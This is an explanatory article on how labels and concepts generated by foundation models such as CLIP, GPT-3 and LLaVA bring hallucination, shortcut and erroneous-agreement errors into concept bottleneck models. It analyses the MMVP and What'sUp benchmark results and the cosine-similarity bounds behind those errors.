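# Hallucination and shortcut learning as sources of error in labels and concepts generated by foundation models

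## What is automatically generated supervision?

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples paired with answers, such as a photograph of a bird paired with the bird's name. These answers are the supervision. Subject experts or paid crowd workers used to write nearly all of them, but increasingly a foundation model generates them instead. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and reused by others for many tasks. Automatically generated supervision consists of labels, scores, concept annotations or concept names that one model, the annotator model, produces and another, the student model, learns from.

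Cost explains most of the change. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and each photograph is labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour or head pattern. That is about 3.7 million judgements for a small dataset. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, a general collection with about 1.28 million training photographs. A model made the nearly six billion judgements this required, and the longest training run took 20 hours on one graphics processor. According to *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), expert annotations are expensive and often missing, and accepting a model's annotations, which are not entirely reliable, opens the method to many more tasks.

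### What the annotator model supplies

The simplest product is a similarity score, a number that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that scores from OpenAI's image-text model CLIP were used to filter the two billion image-caption pairs of the public LAION-2B dataset. Later open versions of CLIP were trained on the pairs that passed.

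A model can also answer yes or no when asked whether an image shows a given property. An object detector draws a bounding box, a rectangle around the place where it locates the property, and gives a confidence value. The developers of Kosmos-2, a model that links phrases to image regions, extracted the nouns from web captions and used a detector to draw boxes around the matching objects. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes that this approach is limited by the quality of the detector.

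Other annotators write free text, such as full descriptions or question-answer pairs. A language model can also supply the list of concepts to check for in the images. A mistake in that list means that every image is checked for the wrong concept.

### CLIP and the cosine score

Much of this supervision comes from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works as a vector, and both kinds of vector live in the same space. The match between an image vector u and a text vector v is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

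cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Vectors that point the same way score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. The length of the vectors drops out.

Training uses batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each image could be matched with any caption in the batch, giving about a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are real. For each image, training converts the cosines with all the captions into probabilities and penalises the model for any probability assigned to a wrong caption. It then does the same for each caption across all the images. This process, called contrastive training, pulls real pairs together and pushes the others apart.

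Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption and gave up because it was too slow. A much simpler model that predicted only which words occur, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times faster, and switching it to the contrastive task made it another four times more efficient. But the contrastive task rewards a model only for picking up details that help separate the right caption from the other 32,767 in the batch.

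CLIP can annotate images without further training. It embeds a phrase such as "striped chest" and a photograph, and the cosine similarity between the two embeddings measures how well they match. There is no built-in threshold for deciding whether the concept is present. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found CLIP suited to concepts from everyday photographs, such as "red" or "thorns", but less reliable for specialist ones, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in melanoma. Specialist labels are also the most expensive to get from people.

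### Models that answer in words

A generative multimodal model takes image features as input and generates text. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a simple, standard example. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a trained matrix converts each one into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, receives these vectors along with the user's question and generates the answer one token at a time. LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder or cosine score, so the two models can start from the same image features but process them differently.

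LLaVA is also a student model. Its developers first trained the matrix alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 longer examples. They left the image encoder unchanged throughout. GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images, but was instructed to answer "as if the assistant is seeing the image". People wrote only a few seed examples. GPT-4 had to omit or guess anything in an image that the captions and lists left out.

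Later projects narrowed that gap. *To See is to Believe* (2023) describes a dataset made by giving pictures to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and having it write the text. Students also become annotators. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA with a slightly larger connecting network, to annotate what two images have in common and how they differ.

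### The concept bottleneck model

Most student models do not show which labels caused their errors. A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, is easier to inspect because it first predicts human-readable concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The concept extractor g maps an image x to a row of concept scores, and the inference layer f maps those scores to an answer. The inference layer is usually linear. If the task is to identify species, for example, each species has one weight per concept. The model multiplies the weights by the scores, adds the results, and chooses the species with the highest total. A user can see which concepts contributed most, and can also correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes.

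Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately, each using the true concepts; in sequence, with f fitted to g's predictions; and jointly, with one objective that adds the concept error to the error on the final answer. On CUB, with 112 attributes as concepts, the joint version misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and got about 3% of the concepts wrong. That is a small loss of accuracy for a model that people can query, but training it requires concept labels for every image. A VLM-CBM is a concept bottleneck model that gets those labels from a vision-language model instead of people.

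### One sparrow through the VLM-CBM recipe

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps that the main VLM-CBMs share. Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a Savannah sparrow on a fence post. The bird faces away from the camera, so its chest is hidden. The only label people have supplied is the species name.

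The first step is to generate a list of concepts. In Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For the bird dataset, CUB, they asked only about features. They then deleted concepts that were longer than 30 characters, were too close in meaning to a class name or another concept, or scored low in CLIP even on their best-matching training images. They filtered the concepts again after training. The CUB model used 211 concepts.

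In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) collected 500 GPT-3 sentences per class for their model LaBo. They used a second language model to cut the sentences into short phrases, and removed the class names. A selection step then favoured phrases that CLIP associates with few classes and that together cover the range of candidates. Post-hoc CBM can get its concepts without a language model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up the parts and properties of each class in ConceptNet, an open knowledge graph.

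The first error can enter here. For the sparrow, GPT-3 might correctly list "striped chest" and "yellow eyebrow" but also add something about its song, which an image cannot show. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the concepts of Label-free CBM. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-3 described birds when they asked it about the bird of paradise flower. Asking about things commonly seen around an object carries a separate risk, because it deliberately adds the object's usual surroundings to the vocabulary.

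Next, a model annotates every image. Label-free CBM and LaBo fill a table with CLIP scores, with one row per photograph and one column per concept. The sparrow's row has a number under "striped chest" even though no chest is in view, because CLIP's cosine similarity gives a score for every pair of image and concept.

VLG-CBM, the model of Srivastava and colleagues, labels concepts with an object detector, Grounding DINO. The detector receives the photograph and the candidate concepts and returns boxes with confidence values. The method discards boxes below a threshold, then assigns a 1 to every concept that still has a box and a 0 to the rest. For the sparrow, a confident box on its striped back would produce a false 1 for the chest, and a correct box on the eyebrow with confidence below the threshold would be discarded, leaving a false 0.

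The prompt causes a less visible problem, because it includes only the concepts that GPT-3 proposed for the image's class. If GPT-3 did not list "white throat" for Savannah sparrows, every image of a Savannah sparrow gets a 0 for that concept, even when the photograph shows a white throat. The concept labels therefore depend partly on the species label, which the concepts are supposed to explain.

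The third step trains the concept extractor. Label-free CBM takes an existing network and adds a layer with one unit per concept. Each concept then has two lists of numbers, the CLIP scores of all the training images and the unit's outputs on the same images. Training standardises both lists, cubes every entry, and maximises the cosine similarity between them. Cubing makes the extreme values dominate, so the unit fits most closely the images that CLIP scored highest. If the back-facing sparrow is among them for "striped chest", its error affects training more than an error in the middle of the range. After training, Oikarinen and colleagues dropped every concept whose unit had a similarity to CLIP below 0.45 on validation images. This filter measures only agreement with CLIP, so it cannot catch a concept on which CLIP itself is wrong.

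VLG-CBM trains its extractor on the 0s and 1s as an ordinary classification task. It also crops images to one randomly chosen box and labels each crop with that box's concept. This should weaken the association between a concept and its background, but a crop around the eyebrow may well include the throat, which is then labelled 0 even though it is visible. LaBo and the CLIP version of Post-hoc CBM train no extractor. They send CLIP's scores straight to the last step, both during training and in use, so CLIP's errors directly affect each new prediction.

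The procedure's final step fits a linear layer to the species names. A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at zero, so that each decision rests on few concepts; Label-free CBM ends up with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. LaBo instead keeps all its weights and normalises them. This step can introduce error because fitting gives weight to any concept score that helps predict the species, regardless of what the concept's name means. For example, if the score for "yellow eyebrow" rises when fence posts are present, and Savannah sparrows sit on fence posts, the weight between that concept and the species goes up. This problem, called concept leakage, occurs when concept scores carry information about the final label that is not part of the concept's meaning. High final accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are good.

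In Post-hoc CBM, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add an optional second predictor for cases where the concepts are not enough. It uses the raw image features and bypasses the concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1%, and the gain comes from information that is not in any of the named concepts.

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) finds concepts first and names them afterwards. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each CLIP image vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned vectors. Each entry is treated as a concept and named after the word with the closest text embedding among the 20,000 most frequent English words. Nobody has to guess in advance which concepts CLIP can detect. The naming is the weak point, because some word is always closest, even when none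 fits. An entry that responds to streaked plumage might be named "striped", or given another word that CLIP places nearby. Rao and colleagues found that names were less accurate when the closest word was further from the entry.

*AnyBottle* (2026) presents a variant that starts from a pool of such concepts and adds them one at a time. In each round, it chooses the concept that best explains the current mistakes, guided by an uninterpretable model that uses the same image features. As a result, a person has fewer concepts to inspect.

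| Model | Source of the concepts | Annotation of the images | Trained concept extractor | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3, then filters | CLIP scores | Yes | Sparse linear |
| LaBo | GPT-3 sentences, then selection | CLIP scores | No | Linear, normalised weights |
| Post-hoc CBM | ConceptNet or a labelled concept set | Projection onto CLIP text vectors, or onto vectors learned from labelled examples | No | Sparse linear, optional bypass |
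| VLG-CBM | GPT-3, then the detector as filter | Grounding DINO boxes, converted to 0 or 1 | Yes | Sparse linear |
| Discover-then-Name | Dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, named through CLIP | Autoencoder activations | Autoencoder only, without labels | Sparse linear |

### Random and systematic error

Human labels contain mistakes too, but a student model can tolerate many of them if they are random, meaning that they fall on images by chance. Suppose an annotator gets each crow's wing colour wrong one time in five, independently of the photograph. The majority label over 25 crows is then wrong only about four times in 10,000. Koh and colleagues relied on this to clean the noisy attributes of CUB. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for all crows.

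A systematic error depends on features of the input, so it repeats on similar inputs and does not average out. Suppose the model labeling a set of photographs is wrong one time in five, and every error is on a bird in tall grass. Adding more photographs of birds in tall grass adds more of the same error, and asking the model the same question again will usually produce the same answer.

People also make systematic errors, as the cleaning of CUB shows. It gave every photograph of a species the same labels, so a sparrow with its back to the camera is still labeled with a chest pattern. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a study with human participants that had to exclude such photographs because nobody could have checked the concepts by looking. Systematic errors from foundation models spread further because the same few models label many datasets.

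Debole and colleagues (2025) name three sources of error in foundation models. CLIP is prone to erroneous agreement, in which two semantically different inputs, such as a sparrow with a striped chest and one with a plain chest, receive embeddings with very high cosine similarity. Generative models hallucinate, producing fluent output that is false or that the input does not support, such as a chest pattern for a bird that shows only its back. Both kinds of model can also rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but are not what the answer is about. For example, a model that treats a fence post as evidence for a sparrow may mislabel another bird perched on one.

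## When does CLIP score different images as the same?

CLIP's cosine usually compares a photograph with a phrase, but it can also compare two photographs, and erroneous agreement concerns this second comparison. In *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) define it for an image encoder f and two images x₁ and x₂ that differ in meaning. The encoder makes an erroneous agreement when

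cos(f(x₁), f(x₂)) > τ

where τ is a threshold close to 1, such as 0.95. A computer can check the inequality for millions of pairs. Deciding whether the images differ in meaning is harder, because it takes a second judge.

### From sentences to photographs

The search for different inputs that CLIP scores as the same began with text. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) looked for mistakes by image generators without generating any images. Many generators encode prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so two prompts with nearly the same text vector should produce nearly the same picture. If the prompts mean different things, at least one of the pictures is wrong. They compared every pair of sentences within each of two large collections and kept the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those that a second text model,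 DistilRoBERTa, scored below 0.7. GPT-4 then described the kinds of difference CLIP missed in these pairs.

GPT-4 named 14 kinds of weakness, including negation, numbers, and quantifiers such as "a few" and "many". To test its descriptions, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 82 new sentence pairs for each and counted a pair as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half of the new pairs succeeded. In a manual check, image generators made errors on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. Language models that had to guess CLIP's weaknesses without seeing the original pairs found only two of the 14, so most of the result depended on the search.

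Concept names go through the same text encoder. If a concept list contains both "striped chest" and "chest without stripes", CLIP may well give each image almost the same score for both.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and new co-authors applied the method to images. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, so its training doesn't push it to ignore details that captions rarely mention. They searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs.

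DINOv2 similarity is a convenient but imperfect measure of whether two images differ. A low DINOv2 cosine might reflect a difference that doesn't matter, so people then inspected the pairs. The search also misses different images that both encoders place close together. *Unveiling Glitches* (Ranjan, Wen and Bhat, 2024) made a similar comparison on Flickr8k, a smaller set of captioned photographs, and listed 14 faults, such as confusing action with stillness. The list was derived from captions with help from GPT-3.5, and the paper gives no error rates, so it is better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

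### The MMVP benchmark

Tong's group built a benchmark called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) from 150 CLIP-blind pairs, with 300 questions in total. For each pair, they wrote a simple question about a visible detail that CLIP had missed, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Generative models answer the question for one image at a time and score only if they are correct on both images of a pair, so guessing between two options gives 25% on average.

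In late 2023, GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which means they got at least about 91% of the pairs right, even if every mistake fell in a different pair. The format of the questions does not explain the gap, because GPT-4V still scored only 40.3% when the answer options were reversed and 37.3% when they were numbered instead of lettered.

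Tong's group chose these pairs because CLIP's encoder fails to separate them. The scores therefore don't estimate how often LLaVA-1.5 is wrong about ordinary photographs, or how many erroneous agreements an ordinary training set contains.

GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns. CLIP cannot answer questions, so to test it, Tong's group turned some of the questions into short captions and added new pairs until each pattern had 15. This second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, has 135 pairs, and a model must match both images to their captions to get a pair right. Ten CLIP-type models scored between 19.3% and 39.3%.

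According to *Eyes Wide Shut?*, larger networks and more training data helped with only two of the nine patterns, colour and state. A model with five billion parameters scored 33.3%, lower than the 37.8% of SigLIP, a CLIP variant with under a billion. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports a similar score, 35.6%, for the newer SigLIP 2.

| Visual pattern | Original CLIP ViT-L/14 | Best of the ten models, 2024 | SigLIP 2, 2025 |
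|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Position and relation | 13.3% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Text | 6.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
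| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3% | 53.3% | 40.0% |

Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 percentage points, and the division between two "solved" patterns and seven unsolved ones is not sharp. Three models scored 53.3% on viewpoint, an unsolved pattern, while no model in 2024 scored above 73.3% on either solved pattern. The original CLIP scored 53.3% on colour at its standard image resolution and 20.0% at a higher one, a difference of five pairs. The general ordering is still useful for labelling concepts with CLIP. In a bird dataset, it suggests that labels for wing colour are more trustworthy than labels for a striped chest or the number of toes.

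*Eyes Wide Shut?* tests whether models built on CLIP fail on the same patterns as CLIP. Tong's group sorted the models' MMVP results by pattern and correlated them with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's image encoder. The paper concludes that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to these models.

That is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Each is calculated from nine points, and a correlation of 0.71 from so few points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Google's Bard and Gemini, whose image encoders are not public, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, while GPT-4V's was only 0.31. Bard's and Gemini's encoders may resemble CLIP, or some patterns may be hard for every model.

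### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The GPT-4V result is now out of date. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports 47.3% on MMVP for a generative model with a SigLIP encoder, and 37.3% for one with MetaCLIP, another CLIP variant. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports 51.3% and 63.0% for two of its models, but these look like accuracies on single questions, where guessing gives 50%, rather than on pairs of questions. An MMVP score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures it uses.

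Most progress on CLIP itself has come from further training. In *un²CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attached a frozen image generator to CLIP's image encoder and trained the encoder so that the generator could rebuild each photograph from its vector. This penalises the encoder for dropping visible details. The training raised CLIP ViT-L/14's score on MMVP-VLM from 19.3% to 32.6%, and using the improved encoder in LLaVA-1.5 raised its score on MMVP from 24.7% to 31.3%. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports gains with a related method on six CLIP-type encoders.

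Small differences between such results deserve little attention. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the same CLIP model's score from 17.8% to 24.2% with a method that needs fewer resources. They warn that scores can vary by about three points between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Reported scores for the unmodified model also vary, with three papers giving 17.8%, 18.5% and 19.3% (24, 25 and 26 of 135 pairs).

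*Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (2026) reports the highest MMVP-VLM score here, 61.5%, using a different kind of encoder, a multimodal language model. This is a large improvement on CLIP, but the model still fails on more than a third of the pairs. It also doesn't correct labels that people have already made with the 2021 CLIP model.

Cosine similarity between CLIP image embeddings can mislead even when nobody has selected the images for their CLIP similarity. *Same Space or Not* (2026) gives an encoder four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others, and counts the view with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other three as the encoder's answer. CLIP ViT-L/14 was right 19.0% of the time overall and 9.9% of the time in the "Swap" category, compared with 25% for random guessing. Results this far below chance suggest that something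 else, probably the camera angle, changes the embeddings more than the contradiction does.

### How far apart can two scores be?

For labelling, the practical question is what a high cosine between two images implies for their scores against a phrase. Scale the two image vectors u₁ and u₂ to length 1 and call their cosine r. The squared distance between them is

‖u₁ − u₂‖² = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2 − 2r

Now score both images against a caption with vector t, also of length 1. The two scores are u₁ · t and u₂ · t, and their difference is (u₁ − u₂) · t. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

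|u₁ · t − u₂ · t| ≤ √(2 − 2r)

If the CLIP embeddings of two images have cosine similarity r, their CLIP scores, measured as cosine similarities, can differ by at most √(2 − 2r) for any caption. This limit is 0.316 at r = 0.95, 0.141 at r = 0.99, and 0.1 at r = 0.995. It therefore applies to every concept column in a table of CLIP scores.

Wang and colleagues put the typical margin between the scores of a matching and a non-matching caption at roughly 0.07. The limit at r = 0.95 is more than four times that, so two images can meet the threshold for a CLIP-blind pair and still get scores that differ by far more than this margin. The limit falls below 0.07 only when r is above about 0.9975.

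The limit is also a worst case. A caption reaches it only if its vector points exactly along the difference between the two images. The vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14 have 768 entries, and for a random direction in that space the typical difference at r = 0.95 would be only about 0.011. Captions are not random directions, so the real difference can lie anywhere between near zero and 0.316. It depends on how well the caption's vector lines up with the detail that separates the images, and r contains no information about that. A cosine of 0.95 tells us that a problem is possible, and someone still has to look at the scores. (Other models can sometimes read the missing detail from the same image encoder, so the limit applies to CLIP's score and not to everything the encoder captures.)

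The constraint is tighter when the annotator chooses between two similar captions. Suppose it decides between a, "a sparrow with a striped chest", and b, "a sparrow with a plain chest". Its preference on an image u is u · a − u · b, and it picks a when this is positive. If the cosine between the captions is s, the preference can change from one image to the other by at most

√(2 − 2r) × √(2 − 2s)

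With s = 0.98 and r = 0.995 this is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The annotator labels both birds correctly only if the preference is positive for the striped bird and negative for the plain one, and these two values can differ by at most 0.02. Suppose the striped bird gets a preference of 0.03 for "striped", perhaps partly because that wording suits photographs of sparrows in general. The plain bird then has a preference of at least 0.01 for "striped", and the annotator labels it incorrectly. At r = 0.95 the same two captions would allow a difference of up to 0.063, which is large enough for both labels to be correct.

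### The same caption for both images

Li, Koh and Du distinguish two measures that together reveal this failure. Individual accuracy counts each image separately, while pair accuracy counts a pair only when both images get the right caption. An annotator that gives both images the same caption is right about exactly one of them, so it scores 50% on individual accuracy and 0% on pair accuracy. An annotator that flips a coin for each image also scores 50% on individual accuracy, but 25% on pair accuracy.

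Li and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on What'sUp, a set of photographs in which only the position of an object changes, for example a dog to the left or right of a table. If CLIP is right about exactly one image in a pair, it chose the same caption for both. Such a pair counts as half correct in individual accuracy and as wrong in pair accuracy, so the share of these pairs is twice the gap between the two accuracies. The last column of the table gives this share for their results.

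| Test | Mean cosine of the image pairs | Individual accuracy | Pair accuracy | Same caption for both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp A, left/right | 0.995 | 49.0% | 1.9% | 94% |
| What'sUp A, on/under | 0.971 | 61.7% | 23.3% | 77% |
| What'sUp B, left/right | 0.955 | 54.9% | 10.8% | 88% |
| What'sUp B, front/behind | 0.902 | 51.5% | 7.8% | 87% |
| MMVP, rewritten as captions | above 0.95 by selection | 54.7% | 14.0% | 81% |

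In the first row, CLIP gave both images the same caption in 94% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. What'sUp's photographers made the pairs by moving objects and did not use CLIP to select them, so the result does not depend on a search for images that CLIP confuses.

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to which kinds of pairs CLIP gets wrong. CLIP got only 7.8% of the front/behind pairs right, but their average cosine is 0.902, so a filter at 0.95 would miss many of them. CLIP did better on the on/under pairs, whose average cosine is higher. The 0.95 threshold is useful for finding candidates in a large collection, but it does not separate the images CLIP labels correctly from those it confuses.

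Labels like those in the first row are nearly useless for training a student model. If a thousand pairs of sparrow photographs each show one striped chest and one plain chest, and an annotator always gives both photographs in a pair the same label, half the labels are wrong. Exactly half of the photographs labelled "striped" show stripes, the same proportion as in the whole set.

Such a column can do more damage than random labels. Something the two photographs share, such as the background or the bird's general shape, determines the label, so the student can learn that cue and reproduce the annotator's labels on new photographs very well. A filter that keeps concepts for which the student's outputs match CLIP's, like the one in Label-free CBM, would then keep a unit called "striped chest" that does not detect stripes. With random labels, the student would have no pattern to learn and would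 do badly on new labels from the same source, which would alert its developers.

An ordinary accuracy check can also miss the problem, because most datasets are less balanced than these pairs. If nine out of ten sparrows in a dataset have striped chests, an annotator that labels every sparrow "striped" is 90% accurate. But it is wrong about every sparrow with a plain chest, so its pair accuracy is zero.

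## Does CLIP lose the detail, or does cosine similarity fail to read it?

When CLIP gives two different photographs the same caption, its image encoder may have dropped the detail that separates them, in which case no later step can recover it. Or the encoder's output may still contain the detail, but its cosine similarity with the caption may not reflect it. A better way of reading the output would then fix the labelling error.

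Li, Koh and Du (2024) tried to separate the two explanations in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, the final version of their paper on erroneous agreements. The first version has a toy example in which the detail survives despite a very high cosine. The vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine of 361/365, or 0.989, but their rank correlation, which compares only the order of the entries, is −1, the lowest possible value. The cosine is high because both vectors differ only slightly from (11, 11, 11).

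A caption can be used to distinguish the two vectors only if its own vector points in a suitable direction. A caption vector along (1, 1, 1) has a cosine of 0.997 with both. One along (−1, 0, 1) separates them, with a cosine of +0.074 with the first and −0.074 with the second. The detail can therefore be present and readable even when the two vectors have a cosine of 0.989, provided that the text encoder produces a caption vector in a direction that separates them. The example doesn't show whether this happens in CLIP.

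An experiment can show that CLIP keeps the detail. If any model answers a question about the detail correctly using only the output of CLIP's image encoder, the detail must be in that output. If a model fails, the detail may be missing or the model may be bad at finding it.

### Left and right in What'sUp

What'sUp suits this test because only the position of an object changes within each set of four photographs. Each of its 820 photographs shows two household objects. In subset A, one object is to the left of, to the right of, on or under the other. In subset B, "in front of" and "behind" replace "on" and "under". Li and colleagues divided each set into two pairs of opposites.

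LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V are generative models that use the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, with its weights left unchanged during training. On the left/right pairs of subset A, whose average cosine similarity is above 0.99, CLIP gets 1.9% right, while LLaVA-1.5 gets 93.2%, Phi-3-V 95.1% and LLaMA-3-V 96.1%. On the left/right pairs of subset B, the generative models get between 97.1% and 100%. The encoder therefore can't have lost all information about left and right.

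The result also holds outside these staged pictures. On four tests with images from two general collections, COCO and GQA, CLIP picks the right one of two spatial captions 47% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. LLaVA-1.5 is right 89% to 95% of the time.

The first version of the paper gives 98.1% for LLaVA-1.5 on the left/right pairs of subset A, while the final version gives 93.2%. The model and photographs are the same, but the evaluation changed. In the first version, the model answered in words a question that named both options, such as whether the dog is to the left or to the right of the table. In the final version, it was shown each caption separately and had to say whether the photograph matched it, yes or no. The caption with the higher probability of "yes" counted as its choice. Li and colleagues made the change so that every model would have a numerical score,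 as CLIP does, without human judges or GPT-4, which sometimes misjudged answers.

The change affects about five pairs in a hundred, which is small compared with the gap between LLaVA and CLIP, but it still matters to anyone who wants labels because the wording of the question alters them. Li and colleagues found a larger effect on the on/under pairs. LLaVA's accuracy was quite low when they told it to answer "on or under", so they told it to choose from the two options instead. Rewording the prompt was reasonable for showing that the information can be extracted, but a project without correct answers to check against wouldn't know which wording to use.

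### Which difference between the models matters?

LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP differ in their training data, in the model that handles the text, and in which part of the image encoder's output they use. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 square patches and produces a vector for each, called a patch token, and one for the whole image, called the class token. CLIP's cosine similarity uses only the class token, after a final projection, while LLaVA's language model receives the 576 patch tokens.

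Li and colleagues changed these things one or two at a time. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. A dash means the paper reports no result for that test.

| Model | A, left/right | A, on/under | B, left/right | B, front/behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.9 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| CLIP, trained further on LLaVA-1.5's data | 1.9 | – | 5.9 | – |
| CLIP, trained further with hard negatives | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
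| CLIP with patch tokens | 9.7 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| CLIP with patch tokens and positions | 22.3 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 12.7 |
| CLIP with patch tokens, positions and a stronger text encoder | 10.7 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, public model | 93.2 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with patch tokens | 68.9 | 52.4 | 78.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with the class token only | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
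| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Training CLIP on LLaVA's data did not help. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5's training examples into image-caption pairs and trained CLIP on them with the image encoder frozen. They then added hard negatives, which are false captions made by swapping a phrase for its opposite, such as "on the left" for "on the right". CLIP's score fell to 1.0% in both subsets. Two other CLIP-type models, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, stayed below 5% in all of these runs. LLaVA's data also doesn't seem to focus on spatial relations, since only about 14,000 of its captions and answers contain one of the left/right phrases they searched for. These runs were small, with 512 pairs per batch, and Li and colleagues didn't train any CLIP model from scratch, so they can't rule out that better data in the original training would help.

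The stronger text encoder came from LLM2CLIP, which converted the language model Llama 3 into an encoder for captions. This encoder raised only the front/behind score and lowered the other three. A separate attempt to match individual words to groups of patches reduced the left/right score in subset A to zero.

The paper lists patch tokens and position information among the key reasons for LLaVA's success. Adding both to CLIP raised three of the four scores, but all four are still below the 25% expected from guessing. In the left/right test on subset A, the version with patches and positions chose the right caption for 54.9% of single photographs and for both photographs in 22.3% of pairs. It therefore gave both photographs the same caption in about 65% of pairs, compared with 94% for the original CLIP. It distinguishes the photographs more often, but it frequently swaps their captions.

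The clearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who retrained LLaVA from scratch with a method that needed fewer computing resources. They trained one model with all the patch tokens and another with only the class token. The patch-token model answered 68.9% of the left/right pairs in subset A correctly, and the class-token model answered 8.7%. The class-token model scored below chance on all four tests because it usually gave the same answer for both photographs, as CLIP does.

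### Is the detail missing from the global vector?

This complicates the claim that the encoder is not at fault. The cosine above 0.99 is between global vectors, which LLaVA never uses. LLaVA's success shows that the patch tokens contain the detail, but not that the global vectors do. In the toy example, by contrast, a better reader finds the difference in the same vectors that have the high cosine. *Eyes Wide Shut?* also compared only global vectors when it searched for CLIP-blind pairs, as Li and colleagues point out, so its search could not show what the patch tokens had kept. But a project that labels images with CLIP's ordinary score has only the global vector to work with, so it loses any detail that exists only in the patch tokens.

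It is less certain that the global vector lacks the detail. A language model given one vector instead of 576 has a much harder task and may fail to use information that another method could extract.

A retrieval experiment with coloured shapes gives some reason to think so. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) drew every combination of three shapes from a set of 42 (six forms in seven colours). This gave 13,244 images with captions such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon". Given a caption, CLIP ranked the right image first in only 3.5% of cases. Guessing would succeed about once in 13,244 tries, so CLIP had still recognised a good deal. It most often confused pentagons with hexagons.

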